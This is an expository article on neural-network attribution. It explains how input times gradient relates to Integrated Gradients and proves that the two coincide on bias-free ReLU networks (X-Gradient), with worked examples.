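# X-Gradient attribution and when input times gradient equals Integrated Gradients

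## Two ways of crediting a network's inputs

Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are two methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each produces an attribution, which assigns every input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. In an image the features are pixel values; in a credit model they might be income and age. Input times gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Integrated Gradients usually needs 20 to 300 such pairs of passes, but it satisfies formal requirements that input times gradient fails on networks in general. The two methods give identical numbers on networks whose output grows in exact proportion to the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) named input times gradient X-Gradient for this case in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*.

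Attribution methods address a question posed in *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes: "Why did the model give the answer it did?" A doctor might want to see which pixels of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer might be looking for a fault. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical credit, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture.

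### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the result through an activation function. Hesse and colleagues write the whole layer as

Fₗ(x) = ψₗ(φₗ(Wₗ Fₗ₋₁(x) + bₗ)), starting from F₀(x) = x,

where W holds the weights, b the biases, φ is the activation function and ψ is an optional pooling step that condenses several values into one, for instance by keeping the largest. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

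The most important activation function here is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph consists of two straight lines (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). The glossary gives the example of a neuron with a weighted sum of −2.0, which passes 0.12 to the next layer if it uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. With a ReLU, it would pass 0. Without a nonlinear activation function between them, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

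A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called the logit, and softmax (or a sigmoid when there are two classes) converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution concerns one number at a time, so the analyst picks a class and treats the network as a function F from the input to that class's logit or probability. This choice affects the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1, while Hesse and colleagues use the logit. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) also uses the logit, because the sigmoid flattens at its ends and shrinks the gradients there.

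The gradient of F is the list of its derivatives, one per feature. The derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes as feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, however many features there are. In a linear model the derivatives are the coefficients, which are the same at every input. In a ReLU network they depend on which neurons are active, so the gradient at one image can differ from the gradient at a slightly darker copy of it.

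### Input times gradient

People who work with linear models have a habit of multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. The products add up to the prediction less the intercept, so they account for all of it. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* starts from this habit and carries it over to deep networks by putting the gradient in the place of the coefficients. The attribution for feature i is then

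xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ.

The *Input X Gradient* documentation page for Captum, a software library for attribution, credits the method to *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). That paper proposed a different method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and compared it with input times gradient. The paper found that multiplying the gradient by the input gave much cleaner pictures than the gradient alone. But on a network trained to recognise two DNA patterns in a 200-letter sequence, the gradient-based scores missed one of the patterns, while DeepLIFT picked up both.

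Shrikumar and colleagues read the product as a first-order Taylor approximation, that is, a prediction made by following the slope at x in a straight line. Sliding down that slope until every feature reaches zero gives

F(0) ≈ F(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ,

so each product estimates how much of the output would disappear if its feature went to zero. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the slope stays the same all the way down. A feature whose value is already zero gets no credit, whatever its slope. In the DNA network, where four inputs encode each position and only one of them is 1, the product therefore keeps the derivative for the letter actually present and discards the other three.

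Multiplying by the input also changes the question. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an investor who puts x₁ dollars into one scheme and x₂ dollars into another and ends up with a capital of

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂.

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second scheme, where it adds nearly ten times as much to the final capital. Now let x₁ be 100,000 and x₂ be 1,000, which gives a final capital of 115,000. To explain where this capital came from, input times gradient credits the first scheme with 105,000 and the second with 10,000. (The paper prints the second figure as 1,000, which is a slip, because the credits would then not add up to the capital.) The first scheme now ranks higher because the investor put so little into the second.

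Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. The gradient shows how changing an input would change the output. This is useful for designing adversarial perturbations, for example, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier go wrong. The product is meant to show how much each input contributed to the output. Unlike the gradient, it involves a comparison, since "105,000 came from the first scheme" means 105,000 more than if the investor had put nothing into it.

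### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients makes that comparison explicit. The method first appeared under this name in November 2016, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), which examined the Inception image classifier. For a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera", the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions slightly raised the score for "reflex camera", from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the classification could hardly have depended on them. The researchers then gradually dimmed the photograph to black and took the gradient of each dimmed copy. At low brightness, where the score was still rising steeply with brightness, the pixels on the camera had the largest gradients.

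Their remedy was to use the gradients from the whole range of brightness. For an input x and a baseline x′, the reference input from which the method measures change, the attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the derivative along that path, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. With a baseline of zero, the points on the path are scaled-down copies of the input, and the formula becomes xᵢ times the average of ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ. Input times gradient also multiplies by xᵢ, but it uses the derivative at the input instead of the average.

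The attributions sum to F(x) − F(0). By the chain rule, F(αx) changes with α at the rate Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(0), and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the attributions. This also holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give a rigorous proof that covers the functions common deep networks compute.

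The baseline represents the absence of whatever the features might convey. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For image networks they use a black image, and for text they replace each word's encoding with a vector of zeros. They also advise choosing a baseline that the network scores close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs.

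The path is also a choice. The straight line comes from the Aumann-Shapley method in economics, which divides the cost of a joint project among participants by increasing all their demands proportionally from zero. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, adds the participants one at a time and averages over every possible order. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it a credit of 1 and x₂ nothing. Shapley-Shubik gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

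Computers rarely have an exact expression for the integral, so in practice a sum replaces it:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

Each of the m steps requires a gradient evaluation. In the 2017 experiments, 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation network with a very uneven response required 100 to 1,000. Because the exact attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the user can compare the two totals and add steps if they differ. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* returns this discrepancy on request, and its defaults are 50 steps and a baseline of zero. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which runs both methods on tabular data, also uses 50 steps. It uses the class the network predicts for x at every step, since a half-scaled input might well get a different label and the credits would then refer to different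 outputs. According to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*, the number of passes is the number of steps times the number of examples. Explaining 10,000 images at 50 steps each therefore takes 500,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 10,000 for input times gradient.

### What the extra passes buy

Attributions are hard to check by experiment because when a heat map looks wrong, the method may have failed or the network may be relying on the wrong pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. The verdicts in the table follow Hesse and colleagues.

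| Axiom | Requirement | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets non-zero credit | fails | holds |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero credit | holds | holds |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | holds | holds |
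| Completeness | The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | fails | holds |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions | holds | holds |
| Symmetry preservation | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal credit | holds | holds |

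Both failures occur because the attributions don't have to add up to a fixed total. In Integrated Gradients, a feature that does not differ from the baseline gets no attribution, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If only one feature differs, it must therefore get the entire change in output, by completeness. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to find which measurements drive a detector of solar wind disturbances, and gives completeness as one reason for choosing it over simpler gradient methods.

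The axioms single out Integrated Gradients less firmly than its inventors believed. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. They also claimed that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about costs, which never fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can rise or fall. They recovered the result by adding an axiom that rules out negative credit when the output can only rise. Lerma and Lucas disproved the symmetry claim with a deliberately artificial path, but saw this as no reason to give up the straight line. A method that matches Integrated Gradients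 but needs less computation therefore follows a well-behaved convention for sharing credit, though the match doesn't make its answer the only correct one.

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the sum above has only one term, the gradient at the input, so it reduces to input times gradient, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) observes. One step is usually a poor estimate of an integral. In an example on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, Inception recognised a fireboat in a photograph with a probability of 0.999961, but the input-times-gradient credits add up to 0.000046, because the output had levelled off (saturated) long before the image reached full brightness. One step is exact in the investment example because the derivatives are the same everywhere. It can also be exact for a nonlinear function. The gradient of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) is (1,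 0), so input times gradient gives credits of 1 and 0, the same as integrating along the whole path.

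## The proof for outputs that scale with the input

The function min(x₁, x₂) is not linear, but it has a property in common with linear functions that lack an intercept: doubling both inputs doubles the output. Mathematicians call a function homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by any positive number a multiplies its output by a to the power k:

F(ax) = aᵏ F(x) for every a > 0.

The minimum, the ReLU, the absolute value and the vector length √(x₁² + x₂²) all have degree one. The product x₁x₂ has degree two, because doubling both factors quadruples it, and x + 1 has no degree. Hesse and colleagues proved in Proposition 3.2 of their paper that for a function of any degree k ≥ 1, Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline equals input times gradient divided by k, so the two methods are identical when k is 1.

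Research on training often uses "homogeneous" for a different property. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, call a network homogeneous if its output scales with its weights. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has degree L in its weights but degree one in its input, and only the degree in the input matters for attribution.

### From scaling to a single gradient

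Write ∂ᵢF(z) for the derivative of F with respect to its i-th argument, taken at the point z. Start from F(ax) = aᵏF(x), hold a fixed, and differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ, as Hesse and colleagues do in their supplement. On the left, a small change in xᵢ moves the i-th argument of F by a times as much, so the chain rule gives a × ∂ᵢF(ax). On the right, aᵏ is a constant, which leaves aᵏ × ∂ᵢF(x). Dividing both sides by a gives

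∂ᵢF(ax) = aᵏ⁻¹ ∂ᵢF(x).

The gradient is therefore homogeneous too, with degree k − 1. Anyone who knows it at x also knows it at every scaled copy of x, and with a zero baseline the scaled copies of x are the points on the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Putting this into the formula for Integrated Gradients, with α in the place of a, gives

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα

= xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) × ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα

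= (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x).

The derivative at x comes out of the integral in the second line because it does not depend on α. The remaining integral equals 1/k.

One detail needs care. The path begins at zero, where the scaling rule for the gradient says nothing and where F may have no derivative, as with the ReLU. Hesse and colleagues integrate from a small positive number β instead and let β shrink. The integral is then (1 − βᵏ)/k, which tends to 1/k. (For k = 0 it would grow without limit, a case that comes up with normalisation layers.)

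When k = 1, the factor αᵏ⁻¹ is 1, so the gradient is the same all along the path. Its average over the path therefore equals the gradient at the input, and one backward pass gives exactly what the sum over many steps approximates.

For the product F = x₁x₂, the factor k is 2. At (2, 3) the gradient is (3, 2), so input times gradient gives each feature a credit of 6. The total of 12 is twice the output. At a point α(2, 3) on the path the gradient is (3α, 2α), which averages (1.5, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives each feature 3. Dividing input times gradient by k makes the two methods agree. Even without this division, a factor common to all the features changes neither their ranking nor a heat map with colours scaled to its own largest value.

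*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) works out the Integrated Gradients credits for any product of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a zero baseline, the output is 2¹⁰¹, and Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Input times gradient gives each feature 101 times as much as Integrated Gradients does, because the function has degree 101. When a function adds terms of different degrees, no single factor converts one method's credits into the other's. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂² at (1, 1), input times gradient gives 3 and 4, while Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 2, so the two methods rank the features differently.

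### Euler's theorem and the total

The same equation also shows what the credits add up to. This time hold x fixed and differentiate F(ax) = aᵏF(x) with respect to a. The left side gives Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(ax) and the right side k × aᵏ⁻¹ × F(x). At a = 1 this becomes

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) = k F(x),

which is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. For degree one, the input-times-gradient credits add up to the output. The output at zero must itself be zero, since scaling the zero input changes nothing and F(0) = aF(0) for every a. The credits therefore add up to F(x) − F(0), as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to look for a baseline with an output near zero, and here the all-zero input has an output of exactly zero.

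For ReLU networks without biases, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already proved that the output equals the sum of the input-times-gradient products. Two methods can agree on this total and still divide it differently among the input features, so Proposition 3.2 compares the credit given to each feature.

The degree-one case is even older in finance. A bank that must hold capital against losses can divide it among its business lines with the Aumann-Shapley method, from which Integrated Gradients takes its straight line. Many measures of risk double when every position doubles. *A note on representation of BSDE-based dynamic risk measures* (2018) credits Denault with the observation that for such measures the Aumann-Shapley allocation reduces to the gradient. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) calls this special case Euler allocation and cites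 Euler's theorem to explain why it distributes the whole amount. For example, two independent investments with standard deviations of 3 and 4 million have a combined standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 million, of which the gradient rule assigns 1.8 million to the first and 3.2 million to the second. The combined standard deviation is a smooth, curved function of the positions, so the two methods can agree without the straight pieces of a ReLU network.

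### Why kinks do no harm without biases

A ReLU neuron in the first layer switches on or off where its weighted sum plus its bias crosses zero. In two dimensions this happens along a line, where the network's function usually has a kink. If every bias is zero, the line passes through the origin. Multiplying the input by a positive number a then multiplies the weighted sum by a without changing its sign, so neurons that were on stay on, neurons that were off stay off, and each neuron's output is multiplied by a. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's output is also multiplied by a.

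*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) describes the resulting geometry. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and computes a linear formula plus a constant on each. Without biases, the constants disappear and the regions are cones, meaning that each contains the entire ray from the origin through any of its points. The kinks between the cones also consist of rays from the origin, even in deep networks, where they can bend. If x lies inside a cone, so does every point between zero and x, and the path of Integrated Gradients therefore never crosses a kink.

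A network with two neurons is enough to check this:

F = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂).

At (3, 1) the weighted sums are 2 and 5, so both neurons are on and F = 4 − 5 = −1. Near this point, F = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + 2x₂) = x₁ − 4x₂. The gradient is (1, −4), so input times gradient gives credits of 3 and −4, which add up to −1. Halfway along the path, at (1.5, 0.5), the weighted sums are 1 and 2.5, so both neurons are still on and the gradient is still (1, −4). The gradient is the same at every other point between zero and the input, so Integrated Gradients also gives 3 and −4.

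The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −2x₂ cut the plane into four cones, each with its own formula.

| Neurons that are on | Formula for F | Gradient | Example input | Credits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ − 4x₂ | (1, −4) | (3, 1) | 3 and −4 | −1 |
| only x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (2, −2) | (1, −2) | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| only x₁ + 2x₂ | −x₁ − 2x₂ | (−1, −2) | (1, 3) | −1 and −6 | −7 |
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (−3, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

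Within any one cone the network is a linear model without an intercept.

Integrated Gradients can also be computed exactly when the path crosses kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that finds the crossing points and splits the path there. The gradient is constant on each piece, so a feature's attribution is the sum, over all pieces, of its gradient times its change. In a ReLU network without biases, the path from a zero baseline has only one piece.

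If an input lies exactly on a kink, however, so does the whole path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The two values are equal at every point of the path, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it, and both Integrated Gradients and input times gradient are undefined. Software still returns numbers because it assigns the ReLU a derivative at zero, usually 0, but those numbers depend on how the programmer wrote the function. With a derivative of 0, writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives each feature half.

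Kinks take up no volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution almost never lands on one. Photographs with black areas do land on kinks, because a first-layer neuron without a bias has a weighted sum of exactly zero over an all-black patch. This doesn't affect the attributions, because those pixels have the value zero and so receive zero attribution whatever the gradient is.

### X-DNNs and X-Gradient

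The scaling argument works for any layer where multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Fully connected and convolutional layers without biases qualify because they compute only weighted sums. Hesse and colleagues prove it for activation functions with two straight pieces that meet at zero. These include the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs, where the ReLU is flat) and the PReLU, which learns that slope in training. Multiplying an input by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so the same slope applies before and after scaling.

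Average pooling is another weighted sum. Max pooling selects the largest of several values, and scaling them all leaves their order unchanged. It is in fact a small ReLU network without biases. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, write the larger of two numbers as

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, also qualify, since both terms grow by the same factor. The image classifiers AlexNet and VGG consist entirely of layers that qualify, as does a variant of ResNet without normalisation. Sigmoid, tanh and softplus do not qualify, and neither does multiplying two activations together, because that raises the degree. Softmax does not qualify either, so the proof applies to the logit but not to the probability.

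They call a network an X-DNN if F(ax) = aF(x) for every a ≥ 0. Removing all the biases from a network built from qualifying layers makes it an X-DNN. Because removing them after training would usually change what the network computes, in practice one trains it without biases from the start, as they did in their experiments. X-Gradient is the attribution xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ on an X-DNN.

X-Gradient has the same formula as input times gradient, so a library function for input times gradient will also compute X-Gradient. Hesse and colleagues use separate names because input times gradient can be applied to any differentiable model, without guaranteeing that it satisfies particular axioms, while X-Gradient is defined only for X-DNNs, where it provably inherits the axioms of Integrated Gradients. Their comparison also includes Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over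 many baselines and estimates the average from random samples.

| Axiom | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients, many samples | Expected Gradients, one sample | Input times gradient | X-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | holds | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Sensitivity (b) | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Implementation invariance | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
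| Completeness | holds | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Linearity | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Symmetry preservation | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |

The methods in the last three columns require one gradient each. Expected Gradients with one sample fails implementation invariance because its random draw can give the same network different credits on two runs.

The X-Gradient column is valid only for the zero baseline. If the baseline in the worked example were (1, 1), where F = −3, the input (3, 1) would differ from it only in x₁, and completeness would require the credits to add up to −1 − (−3) = 2. Integrated Gradients would give 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. X-Gradient's formula doesn't include a baseline, so it would still give 3 and −4.

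Sensitivity (a) holds because the output of an X-DNN changes at a constant rate along the path from zero to the input, so if the output has changed at all, the slope at the input cannot be zero. The standard counterexample for input times gradient is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets zero attribution despite the change. This function needs the bias inside the ReLU to level off.

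Hesse and colleagues propose one more axiom, nonnegative homogeneity, which requires that scaling the input and the baseline by the same nonnegative factor a also scales the credits by a. X-Gradient satisfies it, and they argue that such predictability is part of what makes a model explainable. But the axiom does little to separate good attribution methods from bad ones. If a method satisfies both this axiom and completeness with a zero baseline, its credits for the input ax must add up to both F(ax) − F(0) and a(F(x) − F(0)), which are equal only if the network's output, measured from F(0), also scales by a.

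Scaling an image's pixel values changes its contrast. When the contrast changes, an X-DNN classifier's logits are all multiplied by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same but the softmax probabilities change. Researchers had wanted this behaviour before, for other reasons. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that denoising networks trained without biases could handle noise levels absent from their training data.

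### How special Integrated Gradients is

X-Gradient inherits its axioms from the slower Integrated Gradients, so its theoretical justification depends on that method's. The original proofs that Integrated Gradients is unique were flawed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace them with theorems showing that it is the only method that satisfies each of several sets of axioms.

Lerma and Lucas challenged the argument from symmetry with a path that is straight when two features have equal values and equal baselines, and deviates from the straight line otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument with a theorem that adds affine scale invariance, which requires the credits to stay the same when someone converts a feature to other units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the input, baseline and model accordingly. This forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs. Among paths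 on which no feature ever reverses direction, only the straight line then preserves symmetry.

The other characterisations do not assume a path. One requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. Another requires that if one model responds to feature j at least as strongly as another model responds to feature i, everywhere between baseline and input, then j gets at least as much credit per unit of change. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies either requirement together with more familiar axioms such as linearity and completeness, and both results cover ReLU networks. A further theorem, for smooth functions, starts from the rule that splits the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents.

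Anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms must also accept Integrated Gradients, but the theorems do not justify the axioms themselves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. X-Gradient produces the right values on X-DNNs but does not satisfy every axiom on its own. For example, converting Fahrenheit to Celsius moves the baseline away from zero and adds a constant to the model, and X-Gradient is not defined for either change.

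### Earlier equivalence results

Before Proposition 3.2, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were known to agree only in narrower cases. A later version of the paper with the two investments, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), compared both methods with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network, and each neuron divides its share among its inputs according to how much each input contributed to the neuron's weighted sum.

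Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT are ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of each activation function replaced by a ratio. LRP uses the ratio of the neuron's output to its weighted sum, and DeepLIFT uses the ratio of their changes from the baseline. For a ReLU, output divided by weighted sum is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the derivative, so LRP equals input times gradient (their Proposition 3). Without biases, a zero baseline produces a zero at every neuron, so changes from the baseline are the same as values and DeepLIFT equals LRP. All three methods are therefore equal on a ReLU network without biases. Ancona and colleagues had only experimental evidence that DeepLIFT comes close to Integrated Gradients, but Proposition 3.2 shows that the match is exact on these networks, so Integrated Gradients equals the other three methods there.

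Their Proposition 4 concerns a stricter standard called Sensitivity-n, which requires the credits of any n features to add up to the change in output caused by setting all n to zero. The methods they study meet this standard for every n only if the model is linear, possibly with an added constant, and in that case the methods all give the same credits. The two-neuron network shows that input times gradient and Integrated Gradients can also agree on a nonlinear model, but that their credits may then not match the effect of deleting a single feature. At (3, 1), the output is −1. Setting x₂ to zero raises it to 3, which matches the credit of −4 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to −2, so the presence of x₁ adds 1, but both methods give x₁ a credit of 3. The effect and the credit differ because the neuron for x₁ − x₂ switches off as x₁ falls from 3 to 0.

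### The converse

How far beyond degree-one functions can exact agreement extend? Hardly at all. Suppose that the two methods give the same credits at every input. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, so input times gradient must satisfy it too:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) = F(x) − F(0).

Let G = F − F(0), which has the same gradient as F, and follow it along a ray by setting g(a) = G(ax). The chain rule gives g′(a) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢG(ax). Completeness at the input ax says that a times this sum equals G(ax). Hence g′(a) = g(a)/a, and the ratio g(a)/a has derivative

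(a g′(a) − g(a)) / a² = 0.

The ratio g(a)/a is constant, so g(a) = a g(1), which means G(ax) = aG(x). This also holds if F has kinks along the ray, because the ratio is constant between kinks and continuous across them. F − F(0) is therefore homogeneous of degree one.

The argument used only the sum of the credits. The completeness gap is the sum of the input-times-gradient credits minus the change in output from the zero baseline. If this gap is zero at every input, then F − F(0) scales with the input, and by Proposition 3.2 each credit equals its Integrated Gradients counterpart. A zero gap at a single input does not prove that the credits match there, because errors in different credits can cancel.

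F − F(0) has to scale with the input, not F itself, so a bias on the output layer is harmless. It adds the same constant to F(x) and F(0) and doesn't change the gradients. Hesse and colleagues use F(x) = ax + b to show why a network with a bias fails to be an X-DNN, since its output at zero is b. Yet input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both give the credit ax here. Removing every bias, as they propose, is therefore stricter than the equality requires. If a network keeps its output bias, the credits add up to the output minus that bias.

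Only biases in hidden layers can make the methods disagree, and even these sometimes cancel. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) contains two hidden biases but equals x + 1 for every x. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) restates a result by Hertrich and colleagues that if a ReLU network computes a function of degree one, setting all its biases to zero leaves the function unchanged. This is because feeding in ax and dividing the output by a has the same effect as feeding in x and dividing every bias by a. If the function scales with its input, the result is F(x) for every positive a, and the biases approach zero as a grows. Combined with the converse, this means that if the two methods agree everywhere on a ReLU network, removing its hidden biases would change its output by at most a constant.

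"Everywhere" includes inputs far outside the data. Pixel values, for example, have a limited range, and a hidden bias may have no effect within it. On inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) equals x, because the neuron with the bias of −2 never switches on, and both methods attribute the whole output to x. Setting that bias to zero would double the output. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) handles this problem in a proof about networks that compute the maximum over a bounded range of inputs. Near the origin, a first-layer neuron with a negative bias is off and can be removed, and one with a positive bias can be replaced by two neurons without biases and a constant passed to the next layer. Repeating this layer by layer gives a network without hidden biases that is at most twice as wide and matches the original near zero. Farther out, a neuron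 with a bias may switch on or off between zero and the input, and beyond that point the two methods can disagree.

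## How hidden biases and curved activations separate the two methods

When the gradient changes between zero and the input, the difference between the two methods can be calculated exactly. For a ReLU network, it depends on where the path from zero to the input crosses kinks and how much the gradient jumps at each one.

### The difference for one feature

Write dᵢ(α) for ∂ᵢF(αx), the derivative with respect to feature i at the point αx on the path. Input times gradient uses its final value, dᵢ(1), and Integrated Gradients uses its average. Integration by parts connects them:

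∫₀¹ dᵢ(α) dα = dᵢ(1) − ∫₀¹ α dᵢ′(α) dα,

where dᵢ′ is the rate at which the derivative changes along the path. Multiplying by xᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) − IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ α dᵢ′(α) dα.

The factor α gives late changes more weight than early ones. If the derivative changes near α = 0, it has its new value along nearly the whole path, so its average is close to that value. If it changes just before the input, the average is close to the old value instead.

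In a ReLU network the derivative is constant between kinks, so the integral becomes a sum over the kinks that the path crosses:

xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) − IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × Σₖ αₖ Jᵢₖ.

Here αₖ is the position of kink k, as a fraction of the way from zero to the input, and Jᵢₖ is the jump in the i-th derivative there.

The two-neuron network from the proof shows the formula at work once its first neuron has a bias of −1:

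F = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂).

At (3, 1) both neurons are still on, so the gradient is still (1, −4) and input times gradient still gives 3 and −4. But the output has fallen from −1 to −3, and the neuron with the bias is now off for the first half of the path, where the gradient is (−1, −2). The average gradient over the whole path is (0, −3), so Integrated Gradients gives 0 and −3. The derivatives jump by 2 and −2 at the kink, α = ½, so the formula gives differences of 3 × ½ × 2 = 3 and 1 × ½ × (−2) = −1, which match the differences between the two methods' credits.

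The bias contributes 2 × (−1) = −2 to the output. Input times gradient leaves this out. Integrated Gradients splits it between the features in proportion to their terms in the weighted sum x₁ − x₂ = 2, which are 3 and −1, so x₁ receives 3/2 of −2 and x₂ receives −1/2 of −2. The same rule holds for any neuron in a network with one hidden layer that switches on along the path from the baseline to the input. The shares always add to one, but they become extreme when large terms nearly cancel in the weighted sum, as in the last row of the table.

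| Input | Output | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −3 | −1 and −2 | −1 and −2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | −3 | 3 and −4 | 0 and −3 | 2 |
| (30, 10) | −12 | 30 and −40 | 27 and −39 | 2 |
| (101, 99) | −297 | 101 and −396 | 0 and −297 | 2 |

At (1, 1) the methods agree because the neuron with the bias stays off along the whole path from zero, and the other neuron has no bias, so the path never crosses its kink. The same holds for every input with x₁ − x₂ below 1. In any ReLU network with biases, the two methods agree at an input if the straight segment from zero to it crosses no kink. If the segment crosses several kinks, the methods can still agree when the contributions of those kinks cancel.

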